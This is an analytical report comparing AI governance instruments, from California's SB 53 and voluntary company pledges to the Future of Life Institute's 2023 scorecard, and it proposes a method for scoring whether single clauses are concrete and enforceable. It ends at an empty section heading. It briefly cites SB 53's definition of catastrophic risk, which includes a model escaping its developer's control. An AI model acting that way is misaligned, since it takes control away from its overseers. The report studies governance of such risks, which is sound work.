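# Comparing AI Governance Proposals: Enforceable Requirements and Voluntary Guidelines

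## The kinds of AI rule being compared

AI governance is the body of laws, standards, company policies and promises that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Since 2023, much of it has concerned frontier AI developers, the small group of companies that train the largest and most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) describes frontier models as the most advanced in existence, able to reason through complex problems, write software and power agents that use digital tools on their own.

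"Most advanced" is of little use as a legal criterion because a model that fits the description this year will be ordinary next year, so some laws use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. The bill sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to perform that many, and 10,000 such chips would take about 116 days. In practice, the threshold therefore applies to developers with a great deal of hardware and money.

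Computation is only a proxy for danger, and California's legislators seem to have recognized this. Their law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts later fine-tuning towards total computation, reserves the heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and requires a state department to reconsider the definitions every year. The legislators also concede that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks. A bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, measures size by money instead. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would cover systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

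SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A rule against such events naturally applies to the developer, because the developer decides how to train and test a model and when to release it.

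Companies have their own reasons to write rules. The heads of six technology companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House on 29 September 2026, promising to develop their technology "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public" (The Tribune, *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*).

### From principles to treaties

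In this report, an "instrument" is any text that sets out how to govern AI. Statements of principle are the least specific kind. The AI Principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, call for things like transparency and accountability without specifying what those require. A company safety framework is more specific. It is a developer's written plan for assessing severe risks from its models and deciding which safeguards they need. One example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company wrote and can change itself.

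A collective pledge is a promise that several developers make together, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made around the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Specialist bodies write technical standards, which describe procedures that any organisation can follow. ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, is an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) serves a similar purpose but is less formal.

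A code of practice can also explain how to comply with a law. The European Union's AI Act puts general duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025, describes in more detail how to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign still have the duties. This arrangement is called co-regulation, where the law sets a general duty and a code written with industry supplies the detail.

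SB 53 is a statute, a law passed by a legislature, so the developers it covers must comply. The most ambitious instruments are treaty proposals. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that regards advanced AI as an extreme danger, published a draft international agreement under which states would cap the computation that anyone may use in training. The draft does not bind any state, and even a treaty in force would bind states first, which would then have to impose its requirements on companies.

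Lawyers divide these texts into soft law, which is voluntary, and hard law, which is legally binding. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI regulation in five jurisdictions, warns that people use the word "regulation" for both. The British government called its policy a "pro-innovation approach to AI regulation" though it contained no legally binding requirements, while the EU's AI Act carries financial penalties. Citizens who mistake voluntary guidelines for binding law may trust AI products more than they should.

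Executive orders, by which a US president directs federal agencies, are difficult to classify as either hard or soft law. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* counts President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 as hard law because it obliged developers of very large models to report the computation they used. Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, places executive orders somewhere between the two because a president can cancel one with a signature. Both are probably right, since whether a duty is binding is a separate matter from how long it will last. The reporting duty was binding until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

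Self-regulation means that an industry makes and enforces its own rules. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) distinguishes it from the weaker practice of voluntary review, in which a company lets others examine a model and the parties exchange information. According to the paper, accountability usually requires standards, transparency, independent evaluation and a way to compare conduct with promises. BBB National Programs runs industry self-regulation schemes, so it has an interest in the distinction, but the distinction is still valid because a company can show a model to the government for a month without having to answer to anyone for what the government found.

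Independent evaluation of this kind is often a third-party audit, in which a body outside the company examines a developer's models or safety practices. The Joint Commitment has each company empower an internal team to check that its controls work. It also has the company partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls, and only this second check is a third-party audit. SB 53 requires less than either. A large developer has to describe how it uses third parties and publish the extent to which they took part, but a developer that used them very little could report that.

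### Binding, concrete, enforceable, enforced

People often conflate four properties when they ask whether a rule "has teeth". A requirement is binding if the law imposes it on developers whether or not they agree. It is concrete if it is exact enough for an outsider to tell whether a developer has met it. It is enforceable if it is binding and a named body can check compliance and penalize breaches. It is enforced if that body actually does both.

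Press coverage of the Joint Commitment shows how easily people mix the terms for binding and voluntary rules. President Trump described it as morally binding, yet Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The Tribune uses the word "mandate" to describe how the document sets out its controls, then a few paragraphs later calls it a voluntary commitment to self-regulation.

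A binding statute can still be vague. Under SB 53, a large developer must review its safety framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". It must send the state a summary of risks from its internal use of models every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that it specifies. The developer also defines the thresholds at which a model's capabilities count as potentially catastrophic, so two companies could set very different thresholds and both comply. But the statute's deadlines for reporting a critical safety incident are precise. A developer has 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Precision seems to vary from clause to clause, so calling a whole law "vague" or "precise" will usually be wrong about part of it.

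Under SB 53, a large developer can also face a civil penalty for breaking its own published framework. This makes the company's commitments binding, but the company chooses how precise they are, which may give a cautious legal department a reason to write them loosely.

The Seoul pledge, by contrast, is partly exact but not legally binding. According to the UK government's press release, the companies agreed to publish safety frameworks and their risk thresholds before the AI Action Summit in France in early 2025. Anyone could have checked online which companies had done so by the day the summit opened, but no authority could have fined those that had not. The companies also agreed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. This commitment is only as exact as the threshold each company chooses, though it sounds far stricter than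 the commitment to publish.

A law can be binding and concrete and name its regulator, but still go unenforced because the regulator has no staff. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers send under SB 53. In a hypothetical case where the legislature paid for a web form but no analysts, developers could file every report on time and nobody would read them. One section of SB 53 does depend on funding. It covers CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, and takes effect only if the legislature funds it. Liu observes that agencies often have too few resources, or are too far from industry, to supply the expertise needed to regulate AI. This last gap is also the hardest for outsiders to see, because a year without penalties could mean either that every developer complied or that nobody checked.

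A voluntary promise can have legal consequences. The US Federal Trade Commission polices deceptive business claims of every kind, and BBB National Programs points to the commission's actions over unsubstantiated AI claims by the companies DoNotPay and Air AI. A developer that advertised a safeguard it did not have might break the same law. Its duty would be to avoid deceiving customers, which is much narrower than a duty to have the safeguard.

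### What soft law is good for

Soft law has some advantages over statutes, most obviously speed. In 2023 the White House obtained commitments from seven companies in July and eight more by September. Liu cites the AI Civil Rights Act, a bill that would require risk reviews before deployment. By contrast with the White House commitments, it has moved slowly: Senator Ed Markey introduced it in 2024 and again in December 2025, and it has not had a floor vote.

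Soft law is also easy to change, which matters because AI changes every few months. Legislators who write a definition or a test into a statute may be stuck with it for years. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, a Utah state representative, told a panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He was arguing against a proposed three-year freeze on state laws, but his point applies to any rule that is slow to revise.

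Soft law also lets companies help write the rules, which gives them less reason to fight those rules and draws on knowledge of their systems that officials lack. This advantage is less specific to soft law than its defenders imply. Anthropic and OpenAI both took part in the negotiations over a binding Illinois law on frontier AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

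Soft law can also be a precursor to hard law. Liu's best example is the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, which began in 2014 as voluntary guidance. In 2016 officials rewrote the yearly audits of federal agencies to use its terms. The next year an executive order and a budget-office memo gave agencies 90 days to report how they were applying it, and an agency that did poorly risked its technology budget. Several states, including Ohio, later gave organisations a defence against data-breach lawsuits if their security programmes followed frameworks of this kind.

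The counter-example is the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a voluntary blueprint that the Obama administration issued in 2012 and meant to turn into law. Industry thought the 2015 draft bill was excessive, advocacy groups thought it had too many loopholes, and no member of Congress sponsored it. Liu attributes the difference to leverage, since the government controlled its agencies' budgets but had no similar power over Facebook or Google. She thinks federal purchasing gives the government leverage over AI companies today. Two cases are limited evidence, though, and even the successful framework is still voluntary for private critical infrastructure. Purchasing power would also influence a developer only to the extent that it wanted federal contracts.

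Soft law mainly lacks consequences for companies that abandon it. A company can drop a pledge and face only some bad publicity, or perhaps none if it never published enough to compare with the pledge. California's legislators gave this as a reason for SB 53, finding that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Government can be opaque too. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary review in which developers give federal agencies early access to unreleased models, and *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) calls the resulting framework secretive.

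Not everyone is sceptical of the newest example, the Joint Commitment. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers it in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulation standard, though with questions still open.

### From July 2023 to late 2026

- **July 2023:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI make voluntary commitments at the White House, among them security testing before release, as EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) records.
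- **September 2023:** Eight more companies join. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presents the promises as a "bridge to government action".
- **Late 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 scorecard, a comparison of governance proposals by an advocacy group, belongs to the same season.
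- **May 2024:** Companies make the Seoul commitments.
- **Later in 2024:** Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53.
- **January 2025:** President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- **July 2025:** The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice appears.
- **September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, which takes effect on 1 January 2026.
- **December 2025:** Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signs the RAISE Act, which, like SB 53, requires safety disclosures and incident reports. Illinois later becomes the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028.
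- **June 2026:** President Trump signs Executive Order 14409. Two days later Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan release a draft federal law that would block some state AI laws for three years. The legal term is preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law.
- **July 2026:** Obernolte introduces the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists independent audits and incident reporting among its uniform national standards.
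- **September 2026:** Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia sign the Joint Commitment.
- **November 2026:** Democrats win both houses of Congress. Trahan outlines a version of the FRONTIER Act that would override only weaker state laws, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a report that she may advance it without Obernolte.

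## The Future of Life Institute's 2023 scorecard

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on the largest AI experiments, to allow time for binding safety standards. On 30 October, two days before the UK's AI Safety Summit began, it issued a table comparing 17 proposals for governing AI against 12 yes/no criteria. The table is part of the institute's *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy* (2023), which also sets out its own policy. Peter Park of MIT did the research for the scorecard, which the institute last updated on 6 November.

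The institute gave most weight to exact, enforceable rules because it expected competition between companies to make voluntary guidelines inadequate. It gave little evidence for this expectation beyond remarking that AI companies acknowledged the risks but had still been "unwilling or unable to slow down". It relied more on a comparison with other dangerous technologies. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission make companies demonstrate that they meet safety standards, and the institute asked why AI should be different. It listed the three agencies below the 17 proposals as non-AI examples, gave each six ticks and no crosses, and left the other criteria blank.

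### The proposals and the criteria

The 17 proposals differ widely in kind. Two oppose restraint altogether: "AI Succession", a talk by the AI researcher Richard Sutton, and the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" by the investor Marc Andreessen. Three are voluntary: deployment guidance from the Partnership on AI (a non-profit with many technology companies as members), Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and a UK government paper on safety processes for frontier AI. Four come from governments acting as lawmakers: President Biden's Executive Order 14110, China's interim rules on generative AI, a compromise draft of the EU's AI Act, and a French revision of that Act.

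Three more are designs for international governance. One is a report by Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) that would extend a system of standards, licensing and liability across borders. The others are an open letter asking for an AI treaty and a draft treaty known as TAISC. The institute expands the last letter of TAISC as "Collaboration", probably by mistake, since *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrows from TAISC, has "Cooperation".

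The remaining five come from scientists and campaigners. They are the paper "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress", the Ditchley Declaration (a joint statement by Chinese and Western scientists), a proposal from the campaign group PauseAI, an essay by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the institute's own Safety Standards Policy.

The institute listed six of its criteria under binding regulation and three under exemptions. The counts below are totals of its ticks.

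| Criterion | What earns a tick | Ticks out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety measures of any kind | Proposing specific safety measures, even if nobody would enforce them | 15 |
| Registration (binding) | Making developers record and submit specified details of a system before training and deployment | 11 |
| Third-party audit (binding) | Requiring a systematic, independent examination of whether a system meets safety measures | 9 |
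| Burden of proof (binding) | Making developers provide evidence of safety before training and deployment | 7 |
| Quantitative risk bounds (binding) | Defining numerical limits on the risk or harm a system may pose | 4 |
| Liability (binding) | Setting out the legal consequences for developers or users if a system causes harm or operates outside its defined limits | 7 |
| Compute limits (binding) | Restricting the computing resources a system may use | 4 |
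| Open source (exemption) | Not exempting open-source or widely released models | 14 |
| Large language models (exemption) | Not exempting large language models | 14 |
| Military AI (exemption) | Not exempting military training and deployment | 12 |
| International body | Calling for a global organisation to oversee AI safety and standards | 10 |
| No human replacement | Not advocating that autonomous AI replace humanity | 16 |

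An audit rule requires an outsider to examine the system, while a burden-of-proof rule bars the developer from going ahead if the evidence about safety is inconclusive. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals on extinction risk from AI, describes placing the burden of proof on the developer as standard practice in high-risk sectors, where a company has to demonstrate safety before it starts.

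Quantitative risk bounds are the most demanding of the criteria. *New AI safety treaty paper out* cites the example of the NRC, which says that damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Across a hundred reactors, that allows for less than one such accident per century on average. Nuclear engineers can estimate the figure from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but it is much less clear how to calculate a comparable figure for an AI model.

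The institute thought its comparison demonstrated "the consensus around necessary safety requirements". The counts only partly support this, because nearly every proposal contains some safety measure, but registration and audits are the only binding requirements that a majority include. The institute also chose the 17 proposals itself, so agreement among most of them doesn't show that most experts agree.

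### How the choice of columns changes the ranking

The institute did not publish totals, but the table invites readers to add them up. The result depends on which columns they include.

| Proposal | All 12 criteria | Six binding criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's essay | 12 | 6 |
| TAISC | 11 | 5 |
| Safety Standards Policy | 11 | 5 |
| PauseAI's proposal | 11 | 5 |
| Ditchley Declaration | 10 | 4 |
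| International AI Organization (Trager and colleagues) | 9 | 3 |
| "Managing AI Risks" | 9 | 3 |
| EU AI Act, compromise draft | 8 | 3 |
| AI treaty open letter | 8 | 2 |
| Chinese policy | 7 | 2 |
| EU AI Act, French revision | 6 | 3 |
| Biden's executive order | 6 | 1 |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | 5 | 0 |
| UK government paper | 5 | 0 |
| Partnership on AI guidance | 4 | 0 |
| Andreessen's manifesto | 1 | 0 |
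| Sutton's talk | 0 | 0 |

The first five proposals rank in the same order under both counts, so the choice of columns matters mostly in the middle of the table. Chinese policy leads the French revision by 7 to 6 on all 12 criteria but trails it by 3 to 2 on the binding ones. Of the binding criteria, the French revision meets registration, audits and burden of proof, while Chinese policy meets registration and liability. Chinese policy leads on the full table because it has all three exemption ticks and the French revision has none. Without those three columns, the French revision leads by 6 to 4.

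Neither ranking is obviously right. The French revision had more binding duties, but by the institute's reading it exempted open-source models, large language models and military AI. Its duties would therefore not have covered most of the systems the summit was about, and someone worried about language models could reasonably prefer the Chinese rules.

Some people also thought that exempting language models was sensible. In November 2023 Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral compared foundation models (general-purpose models on which others build applications) to the C programming language (quoted in Willison, 2023). He argued that governments ban malware but don't regulate C, even though people can use C to write malware. On this view, a cross in the language-model column counts in a proposal's favour.

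Anthropic's policy, a plan for managing catastrophic risks, falls even further, from 5 of 12 to 0 of 6. That is the same score as a talk that, according to the institute, advocates replacing humanity. The result is strange but accurate, because neither text would place a legal duty on anyone.

A count of binding requirements hides real differences between companies because every voluntary policy scores zero. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Safety Policies* scored company policies against a list of best practices and gave Anthropic 82% and Amazon 58%. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is far more pessimistic about the companies, but the reviewer in its *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) still judged some policies "importantly better than others", though none was close to adequate.

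### The Safety Standards Policy

For its own proposal, the institute borrowed Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASL), which sort systems by how dangerous they are. It attached legal duties to the levels and added hardware triggers to the top two. A system belongs to a level if it meets either the level's hardware trigger or its description of capabilities.

ASL-1 covers systems with negligible potential for harm, such as a program that only plays chess, and carries no duties. ASL-2 covers systems with early signs of dangerous capabilities, for example a model whose instructions for building a bioweapon are too unreliable to be useful or contain nothing that a search engine couldn't provide. The developer of an ASL-2 system would have to register with the national authority before training it. National authorities would then audit the model for safety wherever people could use it, both with and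 without access to its internal workings.

ASL-3 begins at 10^26 FLOP. It also includes any system that substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse, shows low-level autonomy, or counts as a "very capable" foundation model under the EU's AI Act. A national authority would have to approve the developer's safety plan before training. Before deployment, the authorities would also have to accept the developer's assessment showing that the risk of major harm was below an authorized level. California's SB 53 later used the same 10^26 threshold but imposed much lighter duties.

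ASL-4 begins at 10^27 FLOP, which would take the 10,000 chips in the earlier example about 1,160 days. It also covers any system that could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defines as AI that can do all economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as a human expert. A new international agency would have to approve the safety plan before training and, before deployment, certify a formal verification, meaning a mathematical proof that the model meets its specification. The specification would include controllability, alignment with human values, and a kill switch that nobody could remove. Until the agency existed, such systems would need approval from the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto them.

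Engineers can prove properties of this kind for some chips and small programs, but nobody knows how to write "alignment with human values" as a mathematical specification, let alone prove that a large neural network satisfies it. In practice, the rule would probably ban deploying ASL-4 systems for the foreseeable future. The institute seems to have wanted something close to this, since it called for developers to stop training ever-larger models until they met safety standards and for an immediate pause on systems that fell short. It argued that society could have the benefits of commercial AI, such as better medical diagnosis, without pursuing AGI.

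Developers of any system above ASL-1 would also be liable for harm their models contributed to, even if someone had stolen the model or the developer had released it openly. The policy scores 11 of 12, missing only the point for compute limits, because its FLOP figures trigger duties but don't set a maximum.

### Testing the method

The Future of Life Institute included itself in the scorecard, chose criteria that matched what it already wanted, and gave itself one of the highest totals. But it published its definitions, so anyone can check the scoring, and it marked itself down on compute limits. It gave the only perfect score to Yudkowsky, who had refused to sign its open letter because he thought the letter asked for too little.

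The institute was more generous to itself on quantitative risk bounds, where it gave its Safety Standards Policy a tick. The definition requires numerical limits, but the policy contains no figure for acceptable risk and leaves that to the authorities. This is a reasonable way to write a framework, and the institute admitted that the policy needed more detail, but a stricter scorer might have withheld the tick.

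Some of the other ticks are harder to justify. In his essay for TIME, Yudkowsky demanded an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, a ceiling on training computation that would fall over time, and tracking of every graphics processor sold. He did not mention audits, liability, numerical risk bounds or the registration of models. Read literally, the essay meets only one of the six binding criteria, compute limits, and so ties with Biden's order. The best argument for the institute's reading is that a ban makes the lesser duties unnecessary for future models, since a model that is never trained needs no audit. Models already in use would still need rules on liability.

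The Ditchley Declaration, reproduced in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), also scored higher than its wording warrants. Its signatories asked for mandatory registration, independent audits, and proof to regulators that systems would not cross certain red lines. But they named no numerical risk bound, and at the international level they asked only for a "coordination process". Without the ticks for risk bounds and an international body, the declaration's score would fall from 10 to 8.

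Max Tegmark, the institute's president, signed the declaration, so the institute had an interest in the results beyond its own row. The declaration came out on 31 October, a day after the scorecard, so the institute must have either seen the text in advance or added the declaration's row in its update.

A simple total gives every tick the same weight, which is hard to defend. A proposal gets one tick for not advocating the replacement of humanity and one for requiring independent audits, though the first criterion only separates Sutton from everyone else. The columns for open source and large language models have identical ticks in all 17 rows, so a total counts the same distinction twice. But any weights would have been the institute's own opinion, and equal ticks at least leave readers free to apply their own weights. Any comparison of whole proposals faces the problems of how to choose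 weights and whether two scorers would agree on the ticks.

A tick also can't show degree. The AI Now Institute's *Appendix 3 Comparison of FDA Mechanisms and AI Regulatory Proposals* notes that the FDA divides medical devices into three classes by risk and has faster routes to approval for some products. The scorecard's row for the FDA has six identical ticks. The Future of Life Institute evidently understood that duties should vary with risk, since the Safety Standards Policy is graduated by level, but its table had no way to show this.

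A text can get ticks in the exemption columns even if its requirements are not legally binding. Anthropic's policy, for example, gets three of its five ticks for not exempting open-source, language or military models. The UK paper gets the same three, and the Partnership on AI gets two of its four ticks this way. A text can also get a tick for an exemption it never discusses. The Ditchley signatories got one for military AI, which they did not mention.

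Still, the institute had a good reason to look at exemptions in October 2023. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) describes the treatment of foundation models as a controversial issue in that month's negotiations over the AI Act, and an exemption could have removed the most powerful systems from the law. A better rule would have awarded these ticks only to texts with at least one binding requirement. That would lower Anthropic, the UK paper and the Partnership on AI to 2 each and leave the Chinese and French scores unchanged.

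The table also scores an essay and a legal instrument on the same scale. Biden's order, signed on the day the scorecard appeared, created a reporting duty and scored 6, while Yudkowsky's essay scored 12 without creating any duties. The totals are useful for comparing proposals, which was the institute's aim, and a government preparing for the summit could have taken ideas from either document. But they don't show how much regulation existed.

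The scorecard also doesn't show how enforceable each proposal was. Although the institute said it focused on enforceable requirements, none of its criteria covers which body would check compliance or what the penalty for a breach would be. The liability criterion comes closest, but liability mostly applies after harm has occurred. The six binding columns record whether a proposal would create a duty, which is only part of what makes a requirement enforceable as this report uses the term. Few of the 17 texts were finished laws, so in 2023 it may have been too early to ask about penalties.

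Finally, a high score means that a proposal is strict, not that it is a good idea. The table has no column for cost, feasibility or side effects. Yudkowsky's perfect score doesn't reflect that he wanted governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike and to accept some risk of nuclear war. Two days later, he added that he did not expect anyone to adopt the proposal. The institute apparently didn't believe that more ticks were always better either, since its own policy leaves out compute limits that it could easily have included.

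### Entries that have since changed

The scorecard dates from autumn 2023, and several of its rows describe texts that no longer apply. President Trump revoked Biden's order, and its nearest successor was Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds some similar tasks in the two orders, but describes the new one as expanding voluntary oversight without introducing licensing. The new order would probably not get the tick for registration, which was the only tick Biden's order had for a binding requirement.

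The two EU rows scored positions in a negotiation that was still under way. A later compromise, which Coulter, Mukherjee and Foo reported from a leaked document, might have exempted open-source models from strict regulation, which would have reversed one of the ticks for the EU compromise draft. inno3's *Open Source and AI* describes the law that the EU adopted in 2024 as having a special regime for open-source systems. Anyone scoring that law by the 2023 criteria would have to decide whether the regime counts as an exemption.

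Campaigners have revised their proposals as well. In October 2024, PauseAI (2024) published a version that would put training runs above 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the institute's threshold for ASL-3, under international control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement now sets out Yudkowsky's position much more exactly, with legal prohibitions on dangerous research and methods of verifying compliance. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, but concede that the political will does not yet exist.

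## How to judge whether one requirement is concrete and enforceable

The Future of Life Institute's scorecard gave a proposal the same tick for audits whether its audit clause was strict or full of gaps. A developer's lawyers would read the clause more closely to find out what the company must do, by when, and what happens if it doesn't. An analyst can read it the same way, using a method that political scientists mostly worked out years before anyone wrote rules for frontier AI.

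### The grammar of institutions

In 1995 Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom proposed a "grammar of institutions", which breaks any statement about how people behave or should behave into up to five components. The blog post *What is an institution?* illustrates the grammar with a village rule about grazing animals.

| Component | In the village rule |
|---|---|
| Who | All villagers |
| Must, may or must not | Must not |
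| Does what | Let their animals trample the irrigation channels |
| Under which conditions | During the harvest season |
| Or else what | They face a fine |

Crawford and Ostrom call a statement with all five components a rule. Without the fine, it becomes a norm. The villagers still have a duty, but anyone who ignores it risks only the neighbours' anger. Removing the "must not" as well leaves a strategy, which just describes what villagers do at harvest time.

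Most voluntary commitments on AI are norms in this sense, and many company statements are only strategies. A developer that writes "we test our models before release" is describing its current practice. If it stopped testing next year, it could argue that it had never promised to continue.

The grammar is harder to apply to statutes because legislators often put the parts of one rule in different places. Basurto, Kingsley and colleagues were the first to code legislation with it, using two American laws. They thought the method could be reliable but described some difficulties in applying it. For example, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (S.B. 315) puts its audit duty in section 10 and the penalty for skipping the audit in section 25, so someone who coded section 10 alone would record a norm.

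Definitions also matter. *IG Parser* (2025), which presents software for this kind of coding, describes Frantz and Siddiki's revision of the grammar, which separates regulative statements, which set out what people must or may do, from constitutive statements, which establish what things are. The Illinois definition of a "large frontier developer" is constitutive. It contains no "must", but doubling its $500 million revenue threshold could free some companies from the audit duty without any change to the audit clause.

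Few researchers seem to have applied the grammar to AI texts. Computer scientists have used a method inspired by it to connect AI policies with research papers on explainable AI and trace how policy and research influence each other, but not to judge whether a rule has force.

An analyst has to check a document's legal status as well as its verbs, because guidance can use "must" just as a statute does. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 101 governance instruments and found 94 requirements phrased as "must", most of them outside hard law. Seven of the jurisdictions, including Japan, Switzerland and South Africa, had no hard-law instrument that covered general-purpose AI.

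### Obligation, precision and delegation

The grammar identifies a clause's components but doesn't measure how exact they are. "Developers must arrange external testing at suitable intervals, or else pay a fine" has all five, but it would be hard to prove that anyone had broken it.

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) uses three dimensions to describe how far international arrangements resemble law. Obligation is the degree to which a commitment legally binds the parties. Precision is how unambiguously the text defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how much authority third parties, such as courts and agencies, have to interpret and apply the rules, resolve disputes and possibly make further rules.

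How binding an arrangement is, how precise it is, and how much authority it gives third parties are all matters of degree, and an arrangement can be strong on one and weak on another. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it gives third parties almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an agreement on security and cooperation in Europe, is moderately precise but explicitly not binding.

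Arrangements can also become more precise and enforceable over time. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was binding, but most of its commitments were very general. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol added precise rules, and states have since developed a procedure for dealing with non-compliance.

Abbott and colleagues rank combinations of obligation, delegation and precision, giving the most weight to obligation and the least to precision. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, is imprecisely worded, but courts have the authority to interpret it. They treat such arrangements as nearly equal to ones that are strong on all three dimensions, though they caution against reading the ranking as a strict order.

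The scheme deliberately doesn't measure compliance or how demanding a rule is. If it included compliance, researchers couldn't use it to test whether more law-like rules lead to more compliance. A non-binding declaration and a treaty could have exactly the same content and score very differently. Abbott and colleagues also don't claim that more legalization is always better.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) applied the three dimensions to international cooperation on AI. It argued that full hard law is rigid and limits states' freedom, so states may do better to relax one or more of the dimensions. They could then reach agreement faster and learn as they went, but they would have less reason to comply. The paper is about designing future agreements and doesn't score existing ones.

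Carvao's rubrics are closer to a scoring tool. They show how much an AI proposal emphasizes different policy attributes, but they compare the priorities of whole proposals and were not designed to test whether a single clause has legal force.

### The clause score

The two schemes complement each other because the grammar covers penalties but not exactness, which Abbott and colleagues measure. Abbott and colleagues deliberately leave enforcement by a sovereign out of their definition because almost no international institution would meet that requirement. It is reasonable, though, to ask about penalties when a rule applies to a company inside one country.

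The clause score combines the two by rating a single requirement from 0 to 2 on obligation, precision, outside checking and sanction. Outside checking means whether anyone other than the developer can find out what happened, which is the part of delegation that matters most for a safety rule.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | The text only recommends, permits or describes the act, or nobody has adopted the text | The developer has promised to do it, but no law requires it | An enacted law requires it, whether or not the developer agrees |
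| Precision | The text gives an aim but no identifiable act | The act is identifiable, but the text leaves open who must do it, what counts as doing it, or when | The text settles all of these well enough for an outsider who knew the facts to judge compliance |
| Outside checking | No outsider has any way to check | Outsiders can check only what the developer chooses to show them | Outsiders can get the evidence they need without relying on the developer's goodwill |
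| Sanction | A breach has no consequence beyond criticism | A breach has a set consequence short of a legal penalty, such as expulsion from a scheme | A named body can impose or seek a legal penalty for the breach |

A requirement is concrete if it scores 2 for precision, and enforceable if it scores 2 for obligation, outside checking and sanction. These results are separate because a regulator can have every power it needs to enforce a duty that nobody can define precisely.

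The score is illustrative, not an established measure, and nobody has tested whether two people scoring the same clause would agree. Some of the boundaries are arbitrary, and three levels are crude, but written tests let readers see where two scorers differ.

The scorer rates one actor and one act at a time, so a sentence requiring a developer to "test and publish" contains two requirements. If a duty has been enacted but has not yet taken effect, the scorer gives it a 2 for obligation and notes its start date. General laws against deceiving customers don't raise the sanction score, because they don't require the safeguard itself.

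### Two audit clauses compared

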